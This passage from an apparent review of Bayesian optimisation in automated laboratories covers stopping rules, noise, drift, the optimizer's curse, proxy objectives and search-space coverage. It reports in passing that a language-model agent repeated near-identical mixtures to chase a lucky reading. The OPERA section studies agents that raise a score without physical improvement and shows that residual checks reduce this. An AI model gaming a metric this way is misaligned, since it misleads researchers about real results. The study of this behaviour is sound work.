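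Wilson recommends making the model more conservative, by using shorter length scales and assuming more variation in the response, and keeping a large fixed budget as a backup. The backup protects against a rule that never stops, but not against one that stops after eight runs. A laboratory would also need a minimum number of runs to prevent that.

### When another experiment isn't worth its cost

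Xie and colleagues compare the expected gain from an experiment with its price. Their rule stops the campaign when

*EI(x) ≤ c(x)* for every untried *x*

where *c(x)* is the cost of the experiment in the same units as the objective. Suppose the chemist would pay $200 for one extra percentage point of yield, and a run costs $50. The cost is then 0.25 points, and the campaign ends when no untried settings offer an expected improvement above 0.25. If some settings need an expensive catalyst that raises the price to $400, those runs have to promise more than 2 points.

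Xie and colleagues judge a campaign by its simple regret plus its total cost, so a longer campaign can score worse even if it finds a better recipe. Suppose each run costs the equivalent of 0.25 points of regret. Stopping after 20 runs with a regret of 4 points gives 4 + 5 = 9. Continuing to 60 runs and reducing the regret to 1 point gives 1 + 15 = 16, which is worse.

They proved that, if the model is right, a campaign using this rule with a suitable acquisition function does at least as well, on average, as one that stops after its first experiment. No general guarantee could be stronger, because each experiment might cost more than the whole possible gain. In simulations with eight settings, the rule came close to the best stopping time in hindsight. It was also competitive on about three-quarters of 35 machine-learning tuning tasks.

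Xie and colleagues prevented the rule from stopping the search during the first 20 evaluations, because early estimates of the kernel settings fluctuate. In the simulations with eight settings, they also averaged the signal over 20 evaluations. Their experiments had no measurement noise, and they leave noisy and batched experiments to future work. Their tests therefore do not cover a laboratory that repeats its measurements or fills 96 wells at a time.

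### What convergence theorems guarantee

Several theorems say that Bayesian optimisation will find the optimum. Srinivas and colleagues proved one for the upper confidence bound. They add up the regret of every experiment in the campaign to get the cumulative regret, *R_T* after *T* runs, and show that with probability at least 1 − *δ*

*R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T)*

Here *C* depends on the noise, *β_T* is the square of the exploration weight *κ*, and *γ_T* is the most information that *T* experiments could give about the response. For common kernels, *γ_T* grows slowly enough that the average regret, *R_T / T*, tends to zero. The best experiment's regret is at most the average, so it tends to zero too. With noisy measurements, the laboratory still has to identify that experiment.

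The guarantee is about the long run and can be very loose in a real campaign. Wang and colleagues calculated an example with four settings, using the standard deviation before any data as the unit. After 500 runs, with the model's standard deviation at the next proposed point down to 0.1, the older upper bound on regret was 2.59 and their improved bound was 1.80. If the starting standard deviation is 15 percentage points of yield, as in the earlier example, 1.80 is 27 percentage points. The theory also required a *κ* of about 13 by then, compared with 2 in the earlier worked example.

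For expected improvement, Bull proved a worst-case bound that shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*) when the response is smooth, the measurements have no noise and the kernel settings stay fixed. Here *n* is the number of experiments and *d* is the number of experimental settings that can vary. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many experiments with three settings and 1,024 times as many with ten. Most searches should do better than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

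These results depend on assumptions that a laboratory can't fully check. Bull also showed that expected improvement may never find the optimum if the algorithm estimates the kernel settings in the standard way. On certain smooth functions with flat stretches, the estimated variation of the response keeps shrinking as results accumulate, so the model understates its uncertainty and the search can permanently miss a better region. Bull proposed a different estimate of the variation that restores convergence. Combining it with a small share of random experiments, such as 1% or 10%, improves the worst-case convergence rate for smooth responses. In the yield campaign, 10% would be six runs.

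A wrong kernel causes a related problem. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, studied responses that the kernel can only approximate, with an error of up to *m*. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), the best bound on total regret after *n* runs then includes an extra term of about *n × m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dividing by *n* leaves *m*, so the bound on average regret no longer tends to zero. If the kernel smooths over a jump where a different crystal forms, *m* could be large.

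A laboratory also cannot count on more data to correct the length scale. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) notes that when the response is a fixed unknown function, rather than a random draw from a Gaussian process, the usual estimate is not guaranteed to approach a correct value. The search makes estimation harder by collecting most of its data in promising areas.

The theorems above also assume that the response does not change during the campaign. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list equipment drift as one way real materials campaigns depart from the standard setting. Suppose a detector gradually loses sensitivity, and the measured yield of any recipe falls by 0.2 points per run. Twenty runs after a record is set, a recipe has to be more than 4 points better to beat it. The best-so-far curve may go flat even though the algorithm is still finding better recipes.

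If the response drifts, for example because a reagent ages, the optimum can move. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) explains that average regret generally can't tend to zero in that case, so theorists instead try to bound it in terms of the rate of drift. In *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016) compared the standard upper confidence bound method, which gives old and new results equal weight, with one version that gradually discounts old results and another that starts afresh at regular intervals. Both versions did significantly better than the standard method, and gradual discounting did best.

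### How physical campaigns stop

All the tests of stopping rules described above used mathematical functions, simulations or machine-learning tasks. Physical campaigns mostly use simpler rules. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe the usual loop as running until the objective stops improving or reaches a target set in advance. A target is often the better rule because the laboratory can check that it has been reached by repeating the experiment, without knowing the optimum. If a process needs a yield of 85%, it may not matter whether 91% was possible.

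Budgets are also common stopping rules, as in the food-colouring campaigns. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which a language model runs chemical screening and ends the campaign when it has answered the stated question or used up the approved budget.

Some stopping rules are meant to catch faults. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a chemistry campaign with a budget of 20 measurements, after which the operator might decide to continue. The software running the campaign was also supposed to stop after five suspicious zero yields in a row. Such a sequence could mean that the instrument had failed to detect the product, and a plateau rule could easily have counted it as convergence.

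People can also stop a campaign when they have learned enough about the region they care about. In *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026), an expert can end the search once the model describes that region accurately enough. A final optimisation step then searches for settings with high predicted output and low uncertainty, because a manufacturer may have to justify the chosen conditions to a regulator. These settings may not have the highest predicted output, and the expert can stop without claiming that nothing better exists elsewhere.

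## Is the best measured result as good as it looks?

The best measured result is usually not as good as it looks. It tends to be higher than the average the same settings would give, because noise helped make it the best reading in the campaign. A result can also be repeatable but still disappointing because the campaign accurately measured the wrong thing.

### Why the highest reading is too high

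Suppose a laboratory tests 50 recipes that all have a true yield of 80%, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each reading is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the true yield, so the laboratory should expect a best result of about 84.5%. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of recipes, from about 3.1 percentage points for 10 recipes to 6.1 for 500.

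*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that the chosen option should on average fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The choice may still be sound, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), but it is a mistake to believe the estimate that came with it. In the example, the laboratory loses nothing by choosing the winner, but it would be wrong to promise anyone 84.5%.

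The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one can then win without luck. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options. When all three were equally good, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. The excess fell to 0.54 when the true values were one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they were three standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation; the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. The late rounds of a campaign are often close to the worst case, because the algorithm is comparing nearly identical recipes around one peak. In the food-colouring experiment, a language-model agent repeated near-identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading.

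A lucky record also makes later improvements harder to detect. Suppose the record is 84.5% and the laboratory then tries a recipe that truly gives 83%, three points better than the others. A single reading of that recipe has only a 23% chance of beating the record, so a rule that stops the campaign when the record plateaus could end it just after the search has found a better recipe.

Expected improvement depends on the record too. In the earlier example, the record was 70%, and the laboratory preferred candidate B (predicted 66 ± 8) to candidate A (predicted 71 ± 1). If the record's settings truly give 67%, the expected improvements become 4.0 for A and 2.7 for B, so A is the better choice.

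### Repeating the winner

The simplest remedy is to make the winning recipe again. The average of four fresh replicates has a standard error of 2/√4 = 1 point and no upward bias, because the laboratory chose the recipe before seeing these readings. The average has to exclude the original reading, which would make it about 0.9 points too high in the 50-recipe example.

A replicate has to repeat the whole experiment, including sample preparation. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes repeated readings, which show how consistent the instrument is, from independent preparations, which also show how much the samples vary. Suppose preparation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the instrument adds 0.9, for a combined standard deviation of about 2. Measuring one sample four times gives a standard error of 1.9 points, hardly better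 than measuring it once, while preparing four samples and measuring each once reduces it to 1 point.

Some laboratories may prefer to retest a shortlist, since the true best recipe may have had an unlucky reading. But the highest average on the shortlist still tends to be too high, though by less than the original best reading. With five equally good recipes and four replicates of each (20 extra runs), it is about 1.2 points too high. Estimating the chosen recipe's performance using only a final set of replicates would remove this bias.

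Smith and Winkler's remedy needs no new measurements. They use Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose true yields vary between recipes with a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 78%, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 2 points. Real differences between recipes then account for 4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8 of the variance in the readings. A reading of 88% is 10 points above average, so the best estimate of the true yield is 78 + 0.8 × 10 = 86%.

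A Gaussian process makes a similar adjustment automatically, using the results of nearby experiments. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), which tunes the design of clinical trials in simulation, therefore recommends the tested settings with the best model prediction rather than those with the best single result. It also calls for an independent evaluation of the recommended settings, since their result during the search may still be too optimistic.

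### The surrogate's noise setting

The model can make this adjustment only if it has a realistic figure for the noise. Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain that if the noise is set to zero, the model must pass exactly through every reading, so it fits small accidental differences as if they were real. If the noise is set too high, the model smooths the response too much.

The table shows both errors for the temperature model used earlier, with a prior mean of 50%, a standard deviation of 15 points and a length scale of 10 °C. In the first case, the true yield is 68% throughout this range, but the readings happened to be 66% at 90 °C and 70% at 92 °C. In the second, the yield has a real, narrow peak of 85% at 90 °C, with readings of 70% at 85 and 95 °C.

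| Noise setting (points) | Case 1: prediction at 95 °C (truth 68%) | Case 2: prediction at 90 °C (truth 85%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 64.0% | 73.5% |

If the model makes no allowance for noise, it treats an accidental difference of 4 points as a rising trend, and the next experiments follow that trend. If it allows for 10 points of noise, it nearly flattens the peak. Even the correct allowance of 2 points doesn't fully solve either problem, because two or three readings can't show whether a difference is real.

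The units of the noise setting are easy to get wrong. Software often rescales the results to a standard deviation of 1 and expects the noise as a variance on that scale. If the measured yields have a standard deviation of 15 points, noise of 2 points corresponds to (2/15)², or about 0.018. Wakabayashi and Otsuka mention values as low as 10⁻⁶, which people use mainly to keep the calculation numerically stable. Here that would mean noise of 0.015 points, far less than a chemist could expect from repeated reactions. Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest using replicates, instrument uncertainty and fitting errors to choose a realistic value, and note that it doesn't have to be exact.

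### Noise that varies across the search space

A single noise setting treats every recipe as equally hard to measure. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the counterexample of an instrument that becomes less reliable near the ends of its range. *tidyHEBO* (2026), which describes an optimiser for such problems, notes that the uncertainty can depend on concentration when chemists measure yield by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The synthesis can vary too. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, a furnace may hold its temperature less steadily when it is very hot, so results at those temperatures differ more from run to run.

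Uneven noise makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the noisiest region produces the most extreme readings. If 50 recipes are again equally good, but half have noise of 1 point and half have noise of 4, the best reading will almost always come from the noisy half and be about 8 points too high. The laboratory would then recommend the least reproducible conditions in the search space, although quieter ones were just as good.

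Some surrogate models estimate a separate noise level for each region. They need more data, because a single reading at each setting can't distinguish noise from a real change in the response. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise using such models when replicates or instrument data support them, and consider constant noise the safer assumption otherwise. A laboratory could start by repeating one recipe in each of two or three very different regions and comparing the spread of the results.

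### Instrument drift

Unlike ordinary noise, drift pushes successive readings in the same direction. If a detector reads 0.1 points higher with every run, the same recipe scores almost 6 points higher at run 60 than at run 1. The best-so-far curve then rises steadily even if the recipes do not improve. Because the algorithm tends to test promising recipes late, the results alone may not show whether the rise comes from better recipes or from drift.

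Running the same reference recipe at regular intervals can help separate drift from real improvement, because any trend in its results must come from the equipment, the materials or the analysis. One control after every tenth run adds six runs to a 60-run campaign. With noise of 2 points, six controls give a drift estimate with a standard error of about 0.05 points per run. That is probably enough to detect a drift of 0.2 points per run, but a drift of 0.1 would be hard to tell from chance.

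The model can also drop old results entirely instead of gradually discounting them. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) fits its surrogate only to a fixed number of the most recent measurements. This suits an instrument that needs constant retuning, but a chemistry campaign with 60 results can't easily do without half of them. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write that systematic demonstrations of methods for handling drift are still scarce in self-driving materials laboratories.

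### Outliers that may be real

A blocked needle or a bubble in a flow cell can produce a reading unrelated to the recipe. Because a Gaussian process is fitted to all the results so far, one bad reading can distort its predictions for similar recipes for the rest of the campaign.

Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, first fit a model that allows for occasional extreme errors. They label any reading far from the model's predictions as an outlier, then fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the rest. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) instead changes the surrogate so that even an arbitrarily large error has limited influence.

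A narrow optimum can look exactly like a fault. In case 2 of the table, a model fitted only to the two readings of 70% would predict about 72% at 90 °C, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points for a new reading. The real peak of 85% is more than three and a half standard deviations above that prediction, so a rule that rejects anything beyond three would throw out the best recipe in the campaign.

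Martinez-Cantin and colleagues found that the check sometimes rejects good readings, especially early on, when the model is poor. If the algorithm loses its latest result, it is likely to propose the same settings again and may reject the new result too. Their method therefore runs the check only at intervals, and only once it has a reasonable number of results. It never deletes a reading permanently, because a better model may later accept it.

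In a physical laboratory, the obvious test is to repeat the suspicious experiment. If 90 °C gives 84% again, a fault is an unlikely explanation. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) uses duplicates this way and treats disagreement between them as a sign of drift or an outlier.

It is also safer to reject a measurement for a defect in its raw signal than for an unexpected yield. In the campaign described in *La Agente Óptima*, a result reached the optimiser only if the peak in the signal was narrow enough. One proposed experiment failed this check twice, with peak widths of 0.28 and 0.22 parts per million. The software allowed a third attempt at the operator's request, partly because the second width was only slightly over the limit and the two yield estimates were consistent. The plan was to stop if that attempt also failed. A firm limit on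 retries matters because a laboratory that kept repeating an experiment until it liked the yield would recreate the optimizer's curse.

### When the score is the wrong target

Replicates can't correct an objective that measures the wrong property. For example, the food-colouring score used only three wavelengths, and Qin and colleagues report that the two search methods matched the second target with mixtures of visibly different colours. Repeating either mixture would have given the same good score.

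Laboratories often measure a proxy because the property they want takes too long to measure. In *Closed-Loop Perovskite Optimization via High-Throughput Optical Proxy Metrics*, Sonneveld, Bloem and Ehrler (2026) want efficient and stable solar cells, but making and testing complete cells would slow the loop, so their robot measures how each film absorbs and emits light. A first campaign varied 20 processing settings over 300 samples and improved the quality of the films. The researchers are now combining the optical measurements into a single proxy for a finished cell's efficiency and stability. A film could score well on this proxy and still make a poor cell, for example because its contact with the next layer is bad.

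A proxy can be used alongside the final measurement. Torresi and Friederich model the process in stages, so the algorithm can use an easier early measurement to select samples for the more demanding final one. In their simulations, this found better solutions faster than using the final measurement alone, under a wide range of conditions. Because the final measurement remains the objective, the algorithm can learn when the proxy predicts it poorly.

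Xu, Wang and colleagues list stopping at a proxy as one of five common reasons why automated campaigns produce less evidence than they appear to. They also describe teams that ran follow-up tests. One searched for battery electrolytes with high conductivity, then tested the ones it chose in pouch cells. Another retested engineered proteins in a different protein-production system.

Automated analysis can go wrong even when the chosen property is the right one. Suppose a by-product leaves the chromatograph at the same time as the product. The software adds their peaks together, and the algorithm may then favor conditions that produce more of the by-product. Every replicate would show the same falsely high yield, but a second method that distinguishes the two substances, such as NMR, would expose the error. Identification can be ambiguous in the same way. The dispute over the A-Lab's reported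 new materials was partly about whether X-ray patterns had been read correctly.

### The OPERA experiments

In *OPERA* (August 2026), Xu, Zheng and colleagues measured how often a score rises without a real improvement. They had language-model agents run three kinds of simulated optical experiment: shaping a laser beam, reconstructing a surface from patterns of projected light, and measuring the phase of light from interference fringes. At each step the agent chose an operation, such as changing the projected pattern, and received a score calculated from the resulting observations. The researchers separately compared the result with the correct answer, which the agent never saw.

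A decision counted as a score increase without physical improvement if the score rose by more than its normal variation between repeated measurements and the match with the correct answer improved by no more than a set tolerance.

Some agents received only the score. Others also received residuals, a set of separate numbers that each showed how far the observations departed from one physical requirement. In beam shaping, for example, a residual measured light outside the intended region. The residuals came from the same observations as the score, so they did not reveal the correct answer. The researchers also varied the instructions, asking some agents simply for the next valid operation and others for an immediate increase in the score. The agents made 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems, with these rates of score increases without physical improvement:

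| Instruction | Score only | Score and residuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the next valid operation | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Prioritise an immediate score increase | 39.0% | 1.9% |

These are percentages of all valid decisions, including those that did not raise the score. The percentage of score increases that were false must have been higher.

False gains had different causes in different tasks. In beam shaping, the score could rise while light spread outside the target, because the score did not fully count stray light. In surface reconstruction, the apparent coverage could increase without any more valid depth measurements. False gains were less common in interferometry, where a better fit to the fringes more often meant a better phase measurement. The difference between the two kinds of feedback held for every model and all 25 combinations of tolerances tested.

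Keeping the residuals separate also helped. In another comparison, the rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the agent also received one number combining all the residuals, and 2.3% when it received them separately. The researchers then ran the agent's chosen operation and five alternatives from the same starting point. In surface reconstruction, agents chose the best of the six operations 2% of the time with only the score and 34% of the time with residuals, while choosing at random would give 17%.

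On 270 further problems, agents with residuals reached the physical target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies. Their advantage over stronger methods was small. They saved 2.6% of the full budget relative to constraint-aware Bayesian optimisation under unfamiliar conditions, and nothing under familiar ones. A fixed rule that used the same residuals without a language model needed only an extra 0.9% of the budget overall. The extra checks therefore seem to account for most of the benefit, rather than the agent's reasoning about them.

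The researchers transferred procedures chosen in simulation to real instruments. In the main surface-scanning test, the transferred procedure used 60% of the available projections, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence of patterns. This result supports the procedures, but the rates of false gains come only from simulations. The residuals covered only problems that the designers already knew about, so they could not reveal to an agent a requirement that nobody had thought to measure.

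### What the checks cost

For the invented yield campaign, a reasonable set of checks would take up about a sixth of the 60 runs:

| Check | Runs | Problem it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same control recipe at regular intervals | 6 | Drift |
| Four fresh replicates of the winner | 4 | A lucky reading |
| A second measuring method on those four samples | 0 | A misread signal |
| The model's estimate reported beside the best reading | 0 | A lucky reading, if the noise setting is realistic |

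The second method needs no extra reactions, but it needs another instrument and someone to interpret the results. Each suspected outlier requires one more run. If the objective was a proxy, the laboratory also has to test the best candidate for the property it wants, which may take longer than the whole campaign.

Using ten of the 60 runs for controls and replicates leaves 50 for the search. If the laboratory chose recipes at random, the ten runs given up would have a 17% chance of including the best of the 60. Even then, the improvement might be smaller than the 4.5 points by which a single best reading can be off.

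Measuring every recipe twice would be a less efficient way to reduce the bias. With 50 runs, the laboratory could test only 25 recipes, and if they were all equally good, the best average would still be about 2.8 points too high. Repeats during the search make more sense when noise is likely to hide a narrow peak. In the simulated campaigns of *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), reducing noise became more important as the response surface became more complex.

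## How much of the search space has a campaign explored?

Most campaigns explore only a small part of their search space. Estimating the size of that part requires an assumption about how far each result applies beyond the settings that produced it. A yield measured at 90 °C probably predicts the yield at 91 °C well and the yield at 120 °C poorly, but the range over which it remains useful depends on the reaction.

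### What "0.2% of the space" means

Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, used a robotic platform to attach iodine to four terminal alkynes, which are molecules with a carbon–carbon triple bond at one end. They wanted to convert more than 80% of each alkyne. Two of their three algorithms managed this for all four in 23 experiments, or about 0.2% of the possible combinations. "The space" could mean several things here:

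| Space | In the alkyne study |
| --- | --- |
| Everything a chemist might consider | Any solvent, catalyst, temperature or reaction time |
| What the equipment can run | Probably includes many temperatures and amounts between those on the grid |
| The search space | A grid of 12,036 combinations |
| The feasible region | The combinations on the grid that would give a valid result, unknown in advance |
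| The points sampled | 23 combinations |
| The explored region | The combinations about which those 23 results give real information |

The 0.2% is 23 experiments divided by the 12,036 combinations in the grid, and the researchers chose what the grid included. They fixed the reaction time at two hours and allowed eight temperatures, 10 °C apart. Their options gave about 338,000 combinations, but they removed more than 96% of these, including those with temperatures above the solvent's boiling point and those that mixed reagents from different chemical routes. With 5 °C steps, the grid would have been nearly twice as large, and the same 23 experiments would have covered about 0.1% of it. Anyone who forgets such choices may mistake what the tools can test for everything that is possible, an error known as the illusion of exploratory breadth.

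A reader could take the 0.2% as a sign of thoroughness, efficiency or ignorance. The case for thoroughness is that the software chose the 11 starting experiments to include every solvent, alkyne, iodine source and catalyst at least once, but the campaign never tried most combinations of those options.

Whether 23 experiments is efficient depends on how rare good conditions are. If one combination in ten would exceed 80%, random picks would need about ten experiments per alkyne, or 40 in total, and 23 would be a modest saving. If only one in a hundred would, random picks would need about 400 in total. The percentage of the search space covered is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure efficiency.

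The remaining 99.8% of the search space matters most for comparing the two chemical routes, one using chloramine with an iodide salt and the other using N-iodosuccinimide (NIS). According to the literature, the NIS route works best above 70 °C with acetic acid as the catalyst, but none of the three campaigns tried those conditions. Four of the 11 starting experiments used NIS and did badly, and one algorithm never selected it again. The campaigns reached the target with good chloramine conditions, but they didn't compare the two routes at their best.

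### How far one result reaches

Suppose every setting runs from 0 to 1, and each result is informative about points within 0.1 of it on each axis. One result covers a fifth of each axis, so covering the whole space takes 5 results with one setting, 5 × 5 = 25 with two, 125 with three and 15,625 with six. The 60 runs of the invented yield campaign, which has three settings, could cover at most 48% of the space. With six settings, they could cover at most 0.4%.

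These figures depend heavily on the assumed reach. If each result is informative up to 0.25 on either side, two experiments cover an axis and only 64 cover all six dimensions. If just two of the six settings affect the yield, 25 well-placed experiments would be enough even with the shorter reach, although the chemist may not know in advance which two.

In a Gaussian process, the length scale determines how far from a measured point the measurement informs predictions. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) set the length scale to half of each setting's range and spread points evenly through the space. With 18 settings, the points were practically unrelated under the model until there were about 3,000. With 24 settings, even 5,000 were not enough. Few physical campaigns vary that many settings, but the perovskite campaign described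 earlier varied 20 over 300 samples.

### The chance of missing a good region

For experiments chosen uniformly at random, the chance of missing a region is easy to calculate. If the region takes up a share *p* of the search space, *n* experiments all miss it with probability

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

So 300 random experiments miss a region of 1% about 5% of the time, while 60 miss it 55% of the time.

The number of settings doesn't appear in this formula, which can be misleading. A square that holds 1% of a two-dimensional space is 0.1 wide, but a six-dimensional cube that holds 1% is 0.46 wide, nearly half the range of every setting. A six-dimensional cube only 0.2 wide holds 0.0064% of the space, and 300 random experiments would miss it 98% of the time. Even if an experiment lands in a good region, a noisy measurement may hide the good result.

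The formula doesn't hold for adaptive experiments, because it assumes that each experiment has the same chance of landing in the region, whatever the earlier ones found. An adaptive algorithm concentrates on places that already look good. If a campaign starts with 20 random experiments and spends the other 280 around one peak, the chance that it has missed a 1% region elsewhere is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Adaptive search can also be much more likely to find the region than the formula predicts, because a slope in the results may lead it there from some distance away. The number of experiments alone doesn't show which of these happened.

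*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a robotics study, tested every point on a grid of about 1,150, so the researchers could replay an adaptive search and see what it missed. The search ran 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes, but it found none of the successes in two sparse regions. In one of them, 12.5% of the grid points were successes, and the search tried 36 points. If those points had been chosen at random, the chance of all 36 failing would have been less than 1%. The adaptive trials mostly followed the corners and edges of the space and the border of the safe zones the search had already found. The search still got a perfect score on one coverage index, because that index only required a trial at every level of every setting.

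An excellent result is poor evidence that a campaign searched broadly. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that expected improvement can choose a next experiment fairly close to the best result, even though uncertainty is higher in empty regions. This happens when the results are too far apart for the model to connect them and the best one is above the prior mean. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) presents evidence that good performance on problems with around 1,000 settings comes from this kind of local search and not from a well-fitted model.

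### Measures of coverage

Different measures of coverage can give very different results for the same experiments. For example, two sets might each contain 64 experiments that vary two settings, each scaled from 0 to 1. One set is an even 8 × 8 grid. The other has one experiment in each corner of the space and the remaining 60 packed tightly beside one of the corners.

| Measure | Even grid | Corners and cluster |
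| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the space inside the convex hull | 77% | 100% |
| Greatest distance from any settings to the nearest experiment | 0.09 | About 0.7 |
| Share within 0.1 of an experiment on both axes | 100% | About 4% |
| Shortest round trip through all the experiments | 8 | About 4 |

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every experiment. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Its size ranks these two sets in the wrong order because it counts the empty middle as explored. The hull is more useful for flagging predictions that go beyond the data, which include any made outside it. Snapp and Brown also note that the region of valid experiments need not be convex, so the hull may include settings where no experiment works.

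Distance to the nearest experiment is simple and needs no model, but it weights every setting equally, so a setting that has no effect on the yield still adds to the distance.

The round trip comes from Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*. They also calculate an entropy from the distances between neighbouring experiments, which is higher when the experiments are spread more evenly. They say a simpler measure, the distance from each new experiment to the best one so far, is flawed because an algorithm could score well by repeatedly returning to the same far corner. Their measures are useful for comparing how widely two algorithms search the same space, but a round trip of 8 can't be converted into a percentage explored.

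Some settings matter more than others, so researchers can divide the distance along each setting by its length scale. Snapp and Brown's rule of thumb is that an experiment about two length scales away accounts for only 5% of the variance at a new point. With the kernel in the earlier temperature example, the figure would be 2%. But length scales change during a campaign, and Snapp and Brown warn that they can shrink as new data reveal finer variation. If everything within one length scale of a result counts as explored, the yield campaign's single result at 90 °C covers 75% of the temperature range when the length scale is 30 °C but only 25% when it is 10 °C.

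An uncertainty map shows the surrogate's standard deviation across the whole search space. It accounts for all the experiments and for noise, which makes it the most complete of these measures if the model is right. But with fixed kernel settings, the uncertainty of a standard Gaussian process depends on where the experiments were run and not on their results. In the temperature example, the standard deviation was 15√(1 − *r*²), which doesn't include the measured yields. A yield of 5% where the model predicted 80% would leave the map unchanged until the software refitted the kernel. The map therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the model is reliable in a region.

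Predictions far from the data depend on the model too. Schilter and colleagues' three algorithms started from the same 11 experiments. The neural-network version predicted poor results for one alkyne in methanol at high temperature, where the Gaussian process version had found good ones. The Gaussian process version wrongly predicted a good region for the same alkyne in another solvent. The researchers also drew a two-dimensional map that placed similar experiments close together and filled the gaps with colour. The map was built from only the 49 experiments in the three campaigns and omits the roughly 12,000 untried combinations, although it looks complete.

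### An optimum at the edge

If the best yields in the invented campaign were all at 120 °C, the highest temperature allowed, the chemist should suspect that a higher temperature would improve them further. Snapp and Brown recommend widening the range in such cases, but this isn't always possible. In their own campaign on printed structures, the best results were at the limit of a material property, and going further would have required a new material.

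*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Search Space* (2019) notes that a search space chosen by people may not contain the overall optimum. The simplest remedy it describes is to double the volume of the space every few rounds. With six settings, doubling the volume widens each range by only 12%, so a distant optimum could take many rounds to reach. The paper proposes a way to calculate when to expand the space and by how much.

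A physical limit is different from a limit that people chose. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* gives the example of engineers making an aircraft wing lighter until it breaks. The best design is just short of failure, and widening the search space past that point would only add wings that break.

Experiments can also cluster at the edges for reasons unrelated to the optimum. Much of a high-dimensional space is near an edge. With six settings, 74% of the volume is within a tenth of a setting's range from some edge. The model's predictions also tend to be less certain there, because it has data on only one side. *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017) counters this by adding imaginary slope measurements at the edges. This assumes that the optimum is in the interior,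 which would be a bad assumption for the wing. Another explanation, from Hvarfner and colleagues, is that a very long length scale makes a setting irrelevant to the model's predictions. The algorithm may then propose an extreme value because the model predicts the same result for any value.

The chemist could help tell these cases apart by repeating the best recipe at 110 and 115 °C with everything else fixed. If the yield falls steadily as the temperature moves away from the edge, a higher temperature is worth trying. If the yield hardly changes, the recipe's position at the edge probably means little.

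### Searches that narrow as they go

Some algorithms leave most of the space unexplored by design. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce et al., 2019) introduced TuRBO, which searches inside a box around the best result so far. The box doubles in width after several improvements in a row and halves after a series of failures. Once the box becomes too small, TuRBO discards it and starts a new one. It can also search several boxes at once and run more experiments in the promising ones.

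The advantage is that the model only has to be accurate inside the box. In one demonstration by Eriksson and colleagues, the model fitted the response almost exactly inside the box but poorly elsewhere. The drawback is a patchy picture of the whole space. With six settings, halving the box's width along each setting leaves one sixty-fourth of its volume. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) adds that TuRBO discards the local model along with the box, and that separate local models lack global consistency.

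The ZoMBI algorithm, from *Fast Bayesian Optimization of Needle-in-a-Haystack Problems* (Siemenn, Li and colleagues, 2022), narrows the search more drastically. It draws the smallest box that contains a few of the best results, erases all the other data, and continues by sampling new points inside the box. If the best three runs of the yield campaign were at 90, 95 and 105 °C, the next stage would consider only temperatures from 90 to 105 °C.

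This can work well when the optimum is very narrow. One test used a database of 146,000 materials, of which 0.82% had a negative Poisson's ratio, meaning they get thicker when stretched. ZoMBI found the most extreme one, with a ratio of −1.7, in about 70 simulated experiments, while TuRBO reached only −0.55 in 100. On a wildfire dataset, however, no method found the lowest value of −12, and ZoMBI levelled off at about −3.5. Siemenn and colleagues suggest that its five starting points may have been too few for such a narrow optimum. The reported curves are medians of each method's best 12 runs, so a typical run may do worse.

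ZoMBI's search box only shrinks, so the algorithm can't later sample a good region left outside it. A report should therefore give coverage as a share of the original search space. If it used the current box instead, the percentage explored would rise every time the algorithm discarded part of the space.

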